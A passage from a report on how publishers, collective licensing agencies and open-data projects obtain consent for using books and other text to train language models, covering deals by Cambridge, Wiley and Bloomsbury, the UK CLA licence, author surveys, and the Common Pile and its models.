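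The publishers have a strong legal case where an author has transferred the whole copyright. The University of Edinburgh tells its staff that academic publishers in this position do not need authors' consent. Even the Guild accepts in *AI Licensing for Authors* that these authors may have no legal rights left, though it calls licensing their work without permission unethical. The case is weaker where the author kept the copyright and granted a list of rights. A right to sublicense the book or make derivative works from it might cover training, but an author who signed in 1998 could object that she had translations in mind. The term "language products" in the BNC's licence raises the same difficulty.

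Many academics care more about credit than money. Their careers depend on being cited, and a model trained on their books may repeat their arguments without naming them. Boston College Law Library notes that Taylor & Francis and Cambridge University Press have both made citation part of their work with AI developers. This partly addresses the concern about credit, but not the objection of academics who did not want their books used at all.

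### Cambridge's letters to its authors

Cambridge University Press thought its contracts probably allowed AI licensing, but it asked its authors anyway. Ben Denne, who runs its academic books programme, said in an interview for Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that the clause on derivative uses "technically" covered it, but that nobody had known about this technology when they signed. In Cambridge University Press' *Uncharted territory*, he added that AI differs from other sublicensing because it can generate new content. The press set up a new process for asking, with about 45,000 books to work through.

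Cambridge University Press sent its first letters to authors about AI licensing in the spring of 2024. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024) published one, which said Cambridge would ask AI companies for limits on how much text they could reproduce, proper citation, and the removal of pictures and other material that belonged to someone else. In October the press was contacting 20,000 authors. Mandy Hill, its managing director, called this a "huge extra investment" that made licensing harder, according to The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors for AI licensing*.

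By January 2025 Cambridge had contacted about 17,000 authors, and a majority had opted in. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* later put the number consulted at more than 40,000, again with a majority in favour. Cambridge has not published an exact percentage. UKSG's *CUP asks authors for AI permission* reports that only a small minority declined, so most of those who did not opt in presumably never answered. Cambridge's rule excluded the books of authors who did not answer.

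This is a much better response than the Thai National Corpus got, where 32% of authors agreed to contribute for free. Cambridge offered money, had its authors' addresses and already had a contract with each of them. Academic authors may also be more willing than novelists, since they write partly to spread their ideas and few of them live on their royalties.

Cambridge requires all of a book's authors to agree, and Denne admitted that "quite a sizable number" of titles were held up because some co-authors had opted in and others had not. If 70% of authors say yes and co-authors decide independently, only about a third of books with three authors could be included. Co-authors probably talk to each other, so the proportion should be higher.

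Cambridge made exceptions to its opt-in rule. For a collection of essays, it asks only the editors and treats their answer as covering all the contributors, because it thinks contacting each one would be impossible. A contributor's chapter may therefore end up in a training set without Cambridge contacting them. New contracts contain an AI clause, which Cambridge removes if the author asks. This makes the rule for new books closer to an opt-out, and authors anxious to get published may hesitate to ask.

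Cambridge University Press pays authors 20% of the net revenue from AI licences. When a company licenses books to train a model, Cambridge divides the fee among the titles. If a company paid $5 million for 10,000 books, each book would earn $500 and its author would get $100. Cambridge would have to charge $12,500 a title to pay the author $2,500, as HarperCollins did.

Denne expected most training licences to run for two to five years. When a licence ended, the company would destroy its copies of the books but keep the models it had already trained, and it would need a new licence for further training. This is the same problem as Gottlieb's, though Denne was open about it.

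Denne called attribution a "red line", and some companies had told him that what he wanted was not possible. A trained model has no record of which book an idea came from, so it cannot reliably give a source. Cambridge has nevertheless signed a deal for part of its list, which it calls "significant revenue-generating" and presents as an example of licensing for training. It has not named the customer or explained how the customer will credit authors.

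### Oxford's silence about its terms

Oxford University Press (OUP), which led the BNC consortium, has disclosed less. In August 2024 it told The Bookseller that it was "actively working with companies developing large language models" on their responsible development and use. It gave no further detail, according to Inside Higher Ed, although its annual report mentioned pursuing AI opportunities with "careful consideration". The University of Edinburgh lists OUP among the publishers with multi-million-pound deals, but does not name OUP's customers or give its prices.

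Nothing in Oxford's statement suggests that the press asked its authors individually, though it may have done so without announcing it. Many of the texts it now advertises to AI developers, such as dictionary data, probably belong to the press itself. But the consortium it led in 1991 told publishers far more about who would use their texts than an Oxford author can learn today from public sources.

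### The deals of 2025 and 2026

Bloomsbury announced its first AI licence in July 2025 and began writing to authors of older academic and professional books in early August (Hershberger, 2025, *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing*). It seems to have found a buyer before asking authors, whereas Cambridge started collecting consent before it had any deal. Finding a buyer first saves a publisher from spending money on clearing books that nobody wants. It also lets the publisher tell authors what they would be agreeing to, if the buyer allows it.

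Bloomsbury authors who opt in to the publisher's AI licensing deal get 20%, according to Friedman's *Bloomsbury notifies authors about AI licensing deal*. The licence is non-exclusive and covers the training of language models. Bloomsbury's *2026 Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) omits the buyer and the price, but shows that the academic division's revenue rose by £24.4 million, to £107.7 million, and its profit before tax and one-off items doubled to £25 million. Bloomsbury attributes the growth mainly to AI licensing. Part of it came from a publisher that Bloomsbury had bought the year before, so the increase is only a rough guide to the licence's value.

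Wiley has published more figures on its AI licensing than anyone else. It signed an $18 million agreement with a third technology company in early 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) reports a later $20 million deal that included other publishers' books. Wiley's chief executive, Matthew Kissner, told investors in the *FQ4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that AI revenue had reached $49 million in the year to April 2026. That brought the three-year total to $112 million.

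| Publisher | Did it ask authors? | Reported income | Author's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Yes | $5,000 a title, including the author's share | 50% |
| Taylor & Francis | Authors say not | $75 million expected in 2024 | Depends on contract |
| Wiley | Not for its early deals, according to the Authors Guild | $112 million over three years | Depends on contract |
| Cambridge | Yes, except contributors to edited books | Not published | 20% of net revenue |
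| Bloomsbury | Yes | Not published | 20% |
| Oxford | Not stated | Not published | Not stated |

Some of the newer deals are for retrieval instead of training. When a user asks a question, a program searches a collection of licensed texts and passes the most relevant extracts to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The publisher can count how often people use each book, and the system can cite the page it found. If an author withdraws, the publisher can remove her book from the collection. Retrieval therefore solves several problems that make training hard to license, and Denne expects it to become the more important business for academic publishers.

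Wiley now has 19 corporate customers that subscribe to collections in this way, including seven of the ten largest drug companies. They typically pay at least $100,000 a year for a single collection. Four developers of language models also buy Wiley's texts for training. Only $8 million of the company's AI revenue in the year to April 2026 was recurring. The rest, about five-sixths of the total, still came from one-off sales, which Wiley associates with training.

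That balance is changing. Wiley expects its recurring revenue to double or triple in the following year, but its total AI revenue to be only a little above $50 million. If the total is $50 million, one-off sales will fall from $41 million to between $26 million and $34 million. In March 2026 the Publishers Association, the British trade body, described a fast-growing market in which the number of active publishers was set to almost double that year, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*. The association was campaigning against a copyright exception for AI, so it had a reason to stress that licensing works. Wiley's forecast suggests that much of the growth may come from retrieval, which does not supply training text.

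Google's partnership with Penguin Random House, Macmillan, Bloomsbury and others lets people who use e-books from Google's store ask questions about the text and turn it into quizzes, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). A publisher can agree to this and still refuse to let anyone train a model on the same books.

### What payment changes

HarperCollins and Oxford stopped replying when the Written BNC2014 team asked them for free samples, and Bloomsbury never answered. All three have since done business with AI companies. Cambridge shows the effect of payment most clearly. It did not ask its authors about free samples, because that would have meant a great deal of unpaid work. Once it could earn money from licensing, it built a system for asking them about AI, even though it thought its contracts probably covered AI already. By 2024, publishers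 also knew that developers were using books without permission, so refusing to sell no longer guaranteed that a book stayed out of a model.

Licences may also help publishers and authors in court. American judges deciding fair use cases consider the effect on a work's market, and rights holders can more easily argue that copying harms the market for training licences if such licences are on sale. Rasenberger openly wanted AI companies to license books instead of relying on fair use. HarperCollins's $5,000 is therefore partly evidence of what a developer will pay to avoid a legal risk, and the price could fall if the courts decide that training needs no permission.

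The prospect of payment can also discourage a publisher from asking its authors for permission. Any author it asks may refuse, delay the sale or want a larger share, so the publisher has a reason to read its old contracts as already allowing the sale. Taylor & Francis and Wiley could sell quickly because they did not ask their authors first. A university press giving away samples would have had much less to gain from the risk of not asking.

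The cost limits which developers can buy licences. At HarperCollins's price, licensing the 1,411 books in the BNC would cost about $7 million, and licensing 100,000 books would cost $500 million, which Microsoft could afford. The entire starting budget for GPT-NL, the Dutch model, would have covered roughly 3,000 books, leaving nothing for computers or staff. Non-exclusive licences allow a publisher to license the same books to a smaller developer at a lower price, but don't require it to.

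Even rich companies may prefer a cheaper alternative to licensing. According to allegations in an American lawsuit, reported in The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*, Apple decided to buy and scan printed books after finding that this cost less than licensing e-books. A second-hand paperback costs a few dollars, so a $5,000 licence is worth buying only if the law requires it or the publisher supplies something a scan does not.

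Buyers have so far shown most interest in academic books and other non-fiction. None of these deals covers a large collection of novels, although fiction and other imaginative writing make up about a fifth of the written BNC. Developers may value facts and reasoning more than stories, or they may expect novelists to refuse. Pan Macmillan told The Bookseller that authors and agents at its meetings were particularly concerned about the training of language models.

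Sellers need a large catalogue as well. A technology company would rather negotiate once for 20,000 books than 400 times for 50, and the legal work on a small contract can cost more than the books bring in. Wiley runs a business called Nexus that licenses books and journals for 41 other publishers, which have nearly 100,000 books between them. Nexus brought in $19 million in the year to April 2026. That is less than $200 per book, though buyers may have taken only some of the books and paid much more for those. Nexus gives small scientific publishers a way into the market, but it deals with publishers, so a novelist who has kept the AI rights to her own books would still have to find a buyer herself or join other authors in a collective licence.

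## A collective licence for AI training in the United Kingdom

British authors who don't want to approach AI companies themselves may be able to license their work through the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA). For more than 40 years, CLA has sold licences that let schools, companies and public bodies copy from books, journals and magazines, so a teacher can photocopy a chapter without asking the publisher. It now offers a similar licence to companies that want to train language models.

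CLA works for two organisations that pass the money on to publishers and writers. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which belongs to four publishers' trade associations, paid publishers £48 million in 2024–25, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) belongs to its members, more than 130,000 writers, and in October 2026 it reported paying them £46 million for the year. Almost all this money comes from older uses such as photocopying.

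### Whether the licence is on sale

PLS and ALCS agreed in April 2025 that CLA should develop the training licence, according to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025). CLA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025 but later moved the date to 2026. In March 2026 PLS began inviting publishers to join. By then CLA had built an online store to hold their texts and started early discussions with AI companies, according to Tobitt's *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (2026).

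Companies can now ask for the licence through an enquiry form on CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* page. CLA has not announced a price or a buyer. It offers to tailor the licence to each customer, so there may be no standard price. In September 2026, Caroline Dinenage, the MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, still spoke in ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) of collective licensing for AI as something for the future.

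In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of another collective scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. But that licence pays publishers for content used in AI search. Search licences are easier to sell than training licences, for the same reasons that make retrieval attractive to academic publishers.

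CLA already sells a different AI permission, which does not cover training. Since May 2025, its new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have let employees put licensed text into a chatbot, for example to summarise a chapter. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) describes the conditions.

### How publishers join

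Any publisher of books, journals, magazines or digital news may join, even if it is not a PLS member. It chooses which works to offer and whether AI companies may use them for training, fine-tuning or retrieval, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. It then provides the texts for CLA's store, which AI companies pay to access. The licence covers text only. A publisher that never answers PLS stays out, just as a publisher that ignored the BNC's letter did.

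Publishers that join can still make their own deals. CLA promises to indemnify buyers against infringement claims by third parties, which the BNC consortium does not do for its users. This gives CLA a good reason to check that publishers own the rights they offer.

The scheme does not cover all British publishing. Some magazine publishers license their work through a separate body, NLA Media Access, which has been considering its own AI scheme. A developer that wanted British books, magazines and newspapers might therefore need at least two collective licences, plus direct deals with any large publishers that stayed out of both.

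### What happens to authors who never answer

A publisher's decision to join is not enough if the author has kept the AI rights. CLA's *AI solution* page directs authors to ALCS, whose relationship with its members differs from PLS's relationship with publishers.

Writers who join ALCS give it a broad mandate to license certain uses of their work. ALCS's *Plain english mandate 2024* (2024) promises "extensive consultation" before it extends an existing scheme, possibly with the Society of Authors, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, literary agents and its own members. ALCS's *Code of conduct 2025* (2025) allows members to ask for their works to be excluded from a scheme. If ALCS applies the same procedure to AI training, a novelist who joined years ago to collect photocopying payments will be included unless she opts out, whereas a publisher will be included only if it opts in.

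Authors who never joined ALCS are a harder problem. In its existing schemes, when records show that somebody has copied a non-member's work, ALCS offers the author membership. If she declines, she still gets any fee she is owed, and ALCS arranges for future licences to exclude her work. This is reasonable for photocopying, because a few extra copies of a chapter do little damage before the author hears about them. But an AI model might have already been trained on her whole book by the time she hears about it.

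ALCS has therefore considered asking the government to approve an extended collective licence, like the one that may cover non-members in Norway. According to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright Licensing*, ALCS would first have to poll its members, publicise the non-members' works that the licence might cover, and set up an effective way to exclude them. In late 2025 it had not decided when to apply, and it wanted to move carefully because an incomplete scheme could help AI companies argue that licensing is too difficult.

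The government's guidance, *Extended collective licensing (ECL)*, gives some protection to members who have already kept a work out of a licensing body's ordinary collective licence. The body should not bring that work back in through the extended licence, and can put it on the scheme's opt-out list. If the body does not know about the work, the member can raise the matter when the body asks for members' consent, or later with the Secretary of State.

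ALCS opposes a copyright exception with an opt-out because authors would have to police uses they cannot control. An extended licence would raise a similar problem, since a non-member who objected would also have to opt out. She would be better off than under the exception, because ALCS would owe her money and she could send her objection to one organisation instead of to every developer. But she would still need to know that the scheme existed. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part blog post, finds serious limitations in every kind of collective licence but considers the extended kind the most balanced compromise.

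In its public descriptions of the licence, CLA does not explain what happens to a finished model when an author or publisher withdraws a work. The Norwegian newspaper agreement and Cambridge University Press both let developers keep models they have already trained, and CLA would probably struggle to sell a licence that did not allow this.

### How the agencies could divide the money

The AI company would pay CLA, which would pass the money to publishers through PLS and to authors through ALCS. The agencies' announcements do not give the split between publishers and authors, or a formula for sharing the money among individual works.

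The agencies' existing payment methods may not help much. Photocopying records show which books people use, so a popular textbook can earn more than an obscure one. A developer that trains on the whole store copies everything in it, so records of that copying would not distinguish between the two textbooks. The agencies could pay by the word, which would favour long biographies over poetry, or pay a flat fee for each title, as in the HarperCollins deal. They could also try to measure how much each kind of text improves a model, as the Mímir researchers did in Norway, but novelists might then get very little.

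### How it differs from the BNC's form

Like Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), the BNC consortium acted as an intermediary between publishers and users, but it had to find each book's rights holder and send a separate request for every title. PLS already has publishers' contact details, and a publisher can offer hundreds of books at once. PLS still has to persuade each publisher, but only once for all developers.

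Rights holders may know less about what they are agreeing to than contributors to the BNC did. The BNC's makers enclosed the user licence with their request. PLS asked publishers to opt in while CLA was still in early talks with possible customers, and CLA intends to adapt the terms to each customer. A publisher can limit the kinds of use it allows, but it could not have known when it joined whether its books would go to a hospital, a small start-up or one of the largest AI companies.

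### What British authors have told surveys

In the summer of 2024, ALCS ran the largest survey of British writers on this question. It emailed its members and advertised the survey on social media. Of the 13,574 responses, about 97% came from writers and the rest from people representing literary estates. Among the writers, 38% described themselves mainly as authors and 31% as academics, and about a fifth lived outside the UK. ALCS published the results in *A Brave New World?*.

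| Question, shortened | Yes | No | Unsure or "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should you be asked for permission if AI models are trained on your work? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
| Would you still want or expect payment if you weren't credited? | 96% | 4% | Not offered |
| If ALCS could secure compensation for training, where individual licences are not viable, would you want to be part of this? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
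| Would you expect to be able to opt out of any licensing scheme? | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Would you be happy to support a licence to use works as prompts? | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| Would you be happy to support a licence to use works for training? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

ALCS emphasised the 81% in its summary, but the 48% is a better guide to whether authors would accept a training licence. The question that produced the 81% began with compensation and included a statement that individual deals were not viable, so the obvious alternative was to get nothing. The later question was directly about a training licence and linked to a description of it. At least 4,511 people who said yes to the first question did not say yes to the second. Most of those who hesitated were unsure rather than opposed, and clear terms might persuade many of them.

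At most about a tenth of ALCS members answered the survey, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to do so. ALCS also had an interest in the result, since it would help to run the licence. When asked whether they would rather license through ALCS or their publisher, 81% of respondents chose ALCS and 4% chose their publisher, but most of them had already joined ALCS.

The Society of Authors polled its members earlier in 2024. According to Wiggin's *AI Licences*, 97% of those polled did not consent to AI developers using their work without permission, credit or payment. This is strong evidence that authors object to what developers have been doing, but it does not show what terms they would accept. A poet who would gladly give permission for free if asked could still have been among the 97%.

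Neither survey seems to have asked whether authors would agree to training for free if asked politely, which is the question that matters most for the BNC's method. The nearest figure is the 4% in the ALCS survey who did not want or expect payment. Some of them may have wanted nothing to do with AI. One respondent explained that taking money might feel like condoning something they strongly opposed. Others were more generous, like the writer who thought that "anyone (or anything) should be free to read any author's oeuvres".

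The 4% is not a firm upper limit, because people who expect payment from a technology company may still help a university for nothing. In Thailand, 32% of authors gave texts to a national corpus without payment. Academics, who were the least worried of the main groups in the ALCS survey, might be the most willing. But if a company sent British novelists the BNC's letter today, asking for free text to train a commercial chatbot, very few would probably sign.

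Endorsements like those that helped the BNC would also be harder to get. In October 2026 the Society of Authors, which had supported the BNC's request, withdrew from a charter on the ethical use of AI about a week after its launch. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to members' anger, and Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, explained that the society wanted time to listen to their concerns. The charter was not a training licence, but the episode gives the society a reason to be cautious about endorsing one.

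### Whether the payments would be worth having

A collective licence divides its income among many people. In September 2026, ALCS shared £12.4 million among 31,569 members, an average of £394 each, according to its *Your distribution questions answered* (2026). This was the smaller of its two annual payments and came mainly from photocopying and from retransmissions of television and other audiovisual work.

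Payments for AI could be much lower. Norway's National Library pays about £3.3 million a year for its newspaper licence. If CLA sold one licence at that price and split all the money equally among ALCS members, each would get about £25, less than the £36 it costs to join. Real payments would be uneven, publishers would take part of the money, and CLA might find several buyers. But paying every member the $2,500 that HarperCollins authors receive for one book would cost $325 million.

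In 2024 ALCS thought it was too early to predict the fees. The agencies' main answer is that the licence is for people who would otherwise get nothing, whom CLA has described as the "medium and long tail" of rights holders. CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a House of Lords committee that direct deals tend to be between large AI developers and large publishers, and that many other rights holders cannot yet reach this market. £25 is better than nothing for an author whose books are out of print, but that is a poor answer to an author who could have sold her rights for more or who would rather her books were not used at all.

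The licence could also leave authors in a weak position against their publishers. *Copyright and AI in the UK*, an academic paper, proposes a legal right for authors and performers to share in the money that publishers and producers negotiate from AI companies. ALCS's involvement may similarly give authors a share of the money from the collective scheme, but it would not affect publishers' private deals.

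### Why an AI company would buy it

Tom West, chief executive of PLS, gave Tobitt three reasons to expect large AI companies to buy the licence. Websites are increasingly blocking the programs that collect text, so good material is getting harder to find. The growing number of lawsuits makes a licence look quicker and safer than a dispute. Companies are also realising that they depend on human writers, whom they "cannot keep starving".

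His first reason is most convincing for specialist journals and magazines, which a developer would otherwise have to get from hundreds of small publishers. It is less convincing for ordinary books, which a developer can buy and scan. The third reason has an obvious flaw, because although all AI companies may need writers to stay in business, each would be better off if only its competitors paid them.

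The value of legal certainty depends on where a developer trains its models. The largest developers say they train mostly in the United States, where fair use might make the licence unnecessary. CLA will have limited bargaining power if a developer can buy one copy of each book and lawfully copy it for training in California.

CLA has a better case with organisations that work in Britain. On its sales page, it suggests the licence for businesses in healthcare, law, finance and education that want to adapt an existing model to their field. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on legal textbooks in London needs permission to copy them, and would probably rather get it from one agency than from each publisher. These customers could give the scheme a steady income, even though the models they adapt may have been trained mostly on books whose authors were never asked for permission.

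## Openly licensed text as free consent given in advance

The Copyright Licensing Agency designed its training licence for authors and publishers who want payment. Other writers have already let everybody copy their work for free by publishing it under an open licence. A developer who finds such a text doesn't have to write to the author for permission or depend on a reply.

The best-known open licences come from Creative Commons, an American non-profit that has offered them since 2002. People have shared tens of billions of works under them, according to Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* (2026). All six licences require users to credit the author. The simplest, Attribution (CC BY), requires little else. ShareAlike licences require anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence, NonCommercial licences forbid commercial use, and NoDerivatives licences forbid sharing altered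 versions.

CC BY and the BNC's permission form both apply worldwide until the copyright expires, and neither brings the author any money. But a publisher that signed the BNC's form allowed one consortium to store part of a book for language research and language products, while an author who chooses CC BY lets anyone copy, change and sell the whole book, and nobody keeps a register of who has it. If she changes her mind, she can stop offering the book under CC BY, but people who already have it can go on using it.

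### What the Common Pile contains

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could train a good language model using only text that was openly licensed or free of copyright. They gathered about eight terabytes from 30 sources, more than 10,000 times as much text as the BNC contains. The work took two years, according to an announcement of the same name by EleutherAI, the research group that had made an earlier collection called the Pile. The Pile included unlicensed text, and copyright complaints had led to takedowns of it.

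The team accepted only licences that let people use, change and share the text for any purpose, which ruled out NonCommercial and NoDerivatives licences. Permission took many forms across the main kinds of material.

| Material | Example | Why the team could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 6.3 million papers from one academic collection | Open licence or public domain |
| Questions and answers | Stack Exchange, a group of advice websites | The sites put users' posts under a ShareAlike licence |
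| Discussions of software | Comments on projects hosted by GitHub | Comments inherit the project's licence |
| Government and law | American patents and court decisions, British parliamentary debates | Public domain or an open government licence |
| Video transcripts | 1.1 million YouTube videos | The uploader chose CC BY |
| Older books | American library books published before 1929 | Copyright has expired in the United States |
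| Recent academic books | Books listed in an open-access directory | Open licence |

The writer did not always choose the licence. Someone who reports a fault in a program on GitHub may never have thought about copyright, but the comment takes on the project's licence. Researchers often publish under open licences because their funders require it. The preprint server arXiv releases the abstract of every paper for any use, even if the author has kept all her rights in the paper itself. These people agreed to a website's or a funder's terms, which is better than no agreement, but the BNC at least asked somebody directly, by letter.

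Companies and writers keep little control over a text once it is openly licensed, as the case of Stack Exchange shows. In July 2024 the company stopped posting complete copies of its sites to the Internet Archive and began requiring people to log in and download each site separately. The Common Pile used copies that members of the public had uploaded that December. The licence allowed this, regardless of what the company or its users wanted by then.

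### Licences from people who did not own the text

Someone who doesn't hold the rights to a novel can still upload a scan of it and label it CC BY, but the label gives no permission to use the text. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". They left out several large collections because they could not be confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licences. These included OpenAlex, an index of academic work, and YouTube Commons, a ready-made set of video transcripts.

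They checked other sources partly by hand. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons labels, but a label often applied only to a photograph on the page. So they examined the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept those that had put all their content under a suitable licence. For YouTube, they chose more than 2,000 channels that published their own material.

A licence on a whole dataset can also mislead. Several large web collections carry an open licence that covers only the work of compiling them. The people who wrote the pages keep their copyright and may not have licensed their text at all.

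These checks reduce the risk but do not remove it. The model card *Comma v0.1-2T*, for one of two language models that the team trained on the collection, warns that its developers cannot guarantee that all the training text was openly licensed. The BNC's makers could not have given a complete guarantee either, but they had a signed form to refer to if somebody complained. A developer who relies on a label on a website may not know who put it there.

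### How the Comma models compare with others of their size

Before training, the team removed badly scanned documents, duplicates and some toxic text from the collection, and gave more weight to the sources that produced better results in small trials. It then trained two models with seven billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model beat comparable models on more than half of the tests. The model card for the two-trillion-token model compares it with three models of the same size, trained for the same amount on unlicensed text. The average in the last row here excludes the two programming tests.

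| Test (scores in %) | Comma | Llama 2 | DeepSeek LLM | OLMo Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional subjects (MMLU) | 49.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| Continuing descriptions of everyday events (HellaSwag) | 64.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| Common sense about physical objects (PIQA) | 72.5 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 44.2 | 26.1 | 43.1 | 18.2 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 57.4 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.6 |
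| Average without programming | 60.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 58.0 |

Comma's average is higher than Llama 2's only because it is much better at programming, which is unsurprising because programmers have published a great deal of code under open licences. On the other nine tests, it is slightly behind. Its worst result is on everyday events. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, whose writers rarely add an open licence.

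For the larger run, the team also had to reuse text to reach two trillion tokens. It went through the same mixture about twice, using some sources up to 16 times. The team expects a better mixture would have produced a better model.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a developer loses by using only open text. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, they trained models with up to 1.7 billion weights on nine text collections, in most cases for 300 billion tokens, and kept everything except the text the same. At every size, models trained on the Comma data or the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection, had worse average results than those trained on any of the curated collections with mixed or unspecified licences. This is better evidence of a loss than the comparison between GPT-NL and Apertus, which differed in much more than their rules on permission.

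A third collection in the experiment did better. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes 211 billion tokens of openly licensed text, other text its makers considered low-risk, and synthetic text. At the largest size, its average was close to FineWeb-Edu's, a strong collection of educational web pages. Nearly all of the improvement came from two tests where practice with instructions and reasoning helps. On the other nine, it averaged 59%, compared with 64% for FineWeb-Edu.

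Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licences alone do not determine how good a model will be. The result supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that consented text is enough to train a good model. Kandpal and colleagues had refused to use text written by language models because nobody had established whether an open licence on such text is valid if the model learned from unlicensed work. A developer who trains on it may be indirectly using authors' work without their permission.

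### How far open models are from the frontier

Kandpal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, which was released in April 2025 and is only slightly larger than Comma. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run used, and it did better on most of the tests. Some of that gap is due to the extra computing rather than the licences. But Qwen3 8B was a small model, much less capable than the best systems of its time.

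Newer models trained only on open or out-of-copyright text have not closed the gap with frontier models. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It was the best open model of its size in the developers' tests, but it did worse than the Comma models. The French company Pleias also makes small models from open data. These models are useful for research and narrow tasks. But the Comma models are about as capable overall as small models from 2023, which puts them far behind the frontier models of December 2026.

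More money for computing would help, but developers would soon run short of openly licensed text. *Common Corpus* (2025) reports about two trillion tokens, which it describes as enough only for small models. It also notes that much open material remains uncollected, so the supply could grow. A developer would still need many times as much text to match the training of Qwen3 8B without heavy repetition.

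### Books whose copyright has expired

Common Corpus mixes openly licensed text with text that is out of copyright. It is about the same size as the Common Pile but covers more languages, so it has much less English. According to Kandpal and colleagues, Common Corpus does not keep full licensing information for every document and includes material from OpenAlex, the index they rejected. This makes it harder to tell which writers chose to share their work.

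Openly licensed text differs from text whose copyright has expired, because expiry removes the need for permission without anyone consenting. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 242 billion tokens of old books from Harvard Library, more than 1,800 times as many as the BNC has. The Google Books team helped Harvard retrieve the volumes, and Microsoft and OpenAI supported the work with gifts. The collection is lawful and very useful for history, but it gives developers no evidence about whether living writers would agree to training.

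Some projects do keep the two kinds of text apart. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918. The developers published a table giving the legal basis for using each document. They labelled a document public domain only where the library holding it had stated that it was free of copyright, which was true of 93% of the documents from the Internet Archive.

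Old books can also be out of copyright in one country and protected in another. Agatha Christie published *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* in 1926, so it is out of copyright in the United States. She died in 1976, so British copyright in it lasts until the end of 2046. A British developer who relied on the American date could infringe copyright even if they used only books published more than 90 years ago.

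The biggest gaps in these collections are recent fiction and popular non-fiction. The Common Pile has modern academic books because universities and funders pay for open publication, but a novelist who lives on her sales has little reason to let anyone print and sell her book. If she wants to give it away online, she will probably choose a NonCommercial licence, which the Common Pile's rules exclude. Hawtin had the same problem with the Written BNC2014, because she found hundreds of open academic books but had to scan the novels.

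The original BNC got modern novels for free because it needed much narrower permission than an open licence gives. A publisher could give part of a novel to dictionary makers without letting anyone else sell it. An open licence can't be limited in this way.

### Credit that a model cannot easily give

Authors who use open licences usually ask for credit instead of money. Someone who republishes a CC BY article can easily name its author, and someone who shares a dataset can list the author of every document. Crediting authors in a trained model's answers is much harder. The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* points out that any sentence from ChatGPT results from training on hundreds of thousands of works.

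Creative Commons suggests that a link to the source of the training data could be enough for developers who want to follow its licences. This would be easy to provide, but few readers would follow the link, and an author would be one name among millions. The BNC similarly acknowledged its contributors in the corpus, but people who used a dictionary made from it did not see their names. Those contributors knew this when they agreed, whereas a Wikipedia editor in 2005 could expect that people who used her article would be able to find the page she had worked on.

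Crediting sources is more practical when a model retrieves texts to answer a question. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) describes two methods. Claude divides the texts it retrieves into numbered pieces and can link a claim to the piece that supports it. Some Pleias models write the answer and a supporting quotation together, though the quotation may not match the source exactly. Neither method credits the works from which the model learned to write.

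Under a ShareAlike licence, anyone who publishes an adaptation of a work must release it under the same licence. Szkalej and Senftleben explain in *Share Alike and ML* that many open projects rely on this condition to stop others from closing off shared knowledge. If a model counted as an adaptation of Wikipedia, the condition would apply to any company that published the model. GPT-NL's developers left out Dutch Wikipedia because of this risk. Creative Commons holds that the ShareAlike and attribution conditions apply only when somebody publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might therefore argue that neither condition applies, although it has used the text as much as a company that publishes its weights.

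### Whether an old licence is consent to training

Someone who put an article under CC BY in 2010 could not have had ChatGPT in mind. Kandpal and colleagues accept that choosing an open licence does not mean a writer thought about language models, but they point out that most such licences allow use in all media and formats "whether now known or hereafter devised".

That phrase is about media and formats, so it helps developers less than it seems to. It clearly covers an e-book reader invented after the author chose the licence, but training a model is a new purpose more than a new format. The licence's general design gives developers a better argument. CC BY does not limit purposes, so the author accepted from the beginning that strangers would use her text in ways she had not imagined and might dislike.

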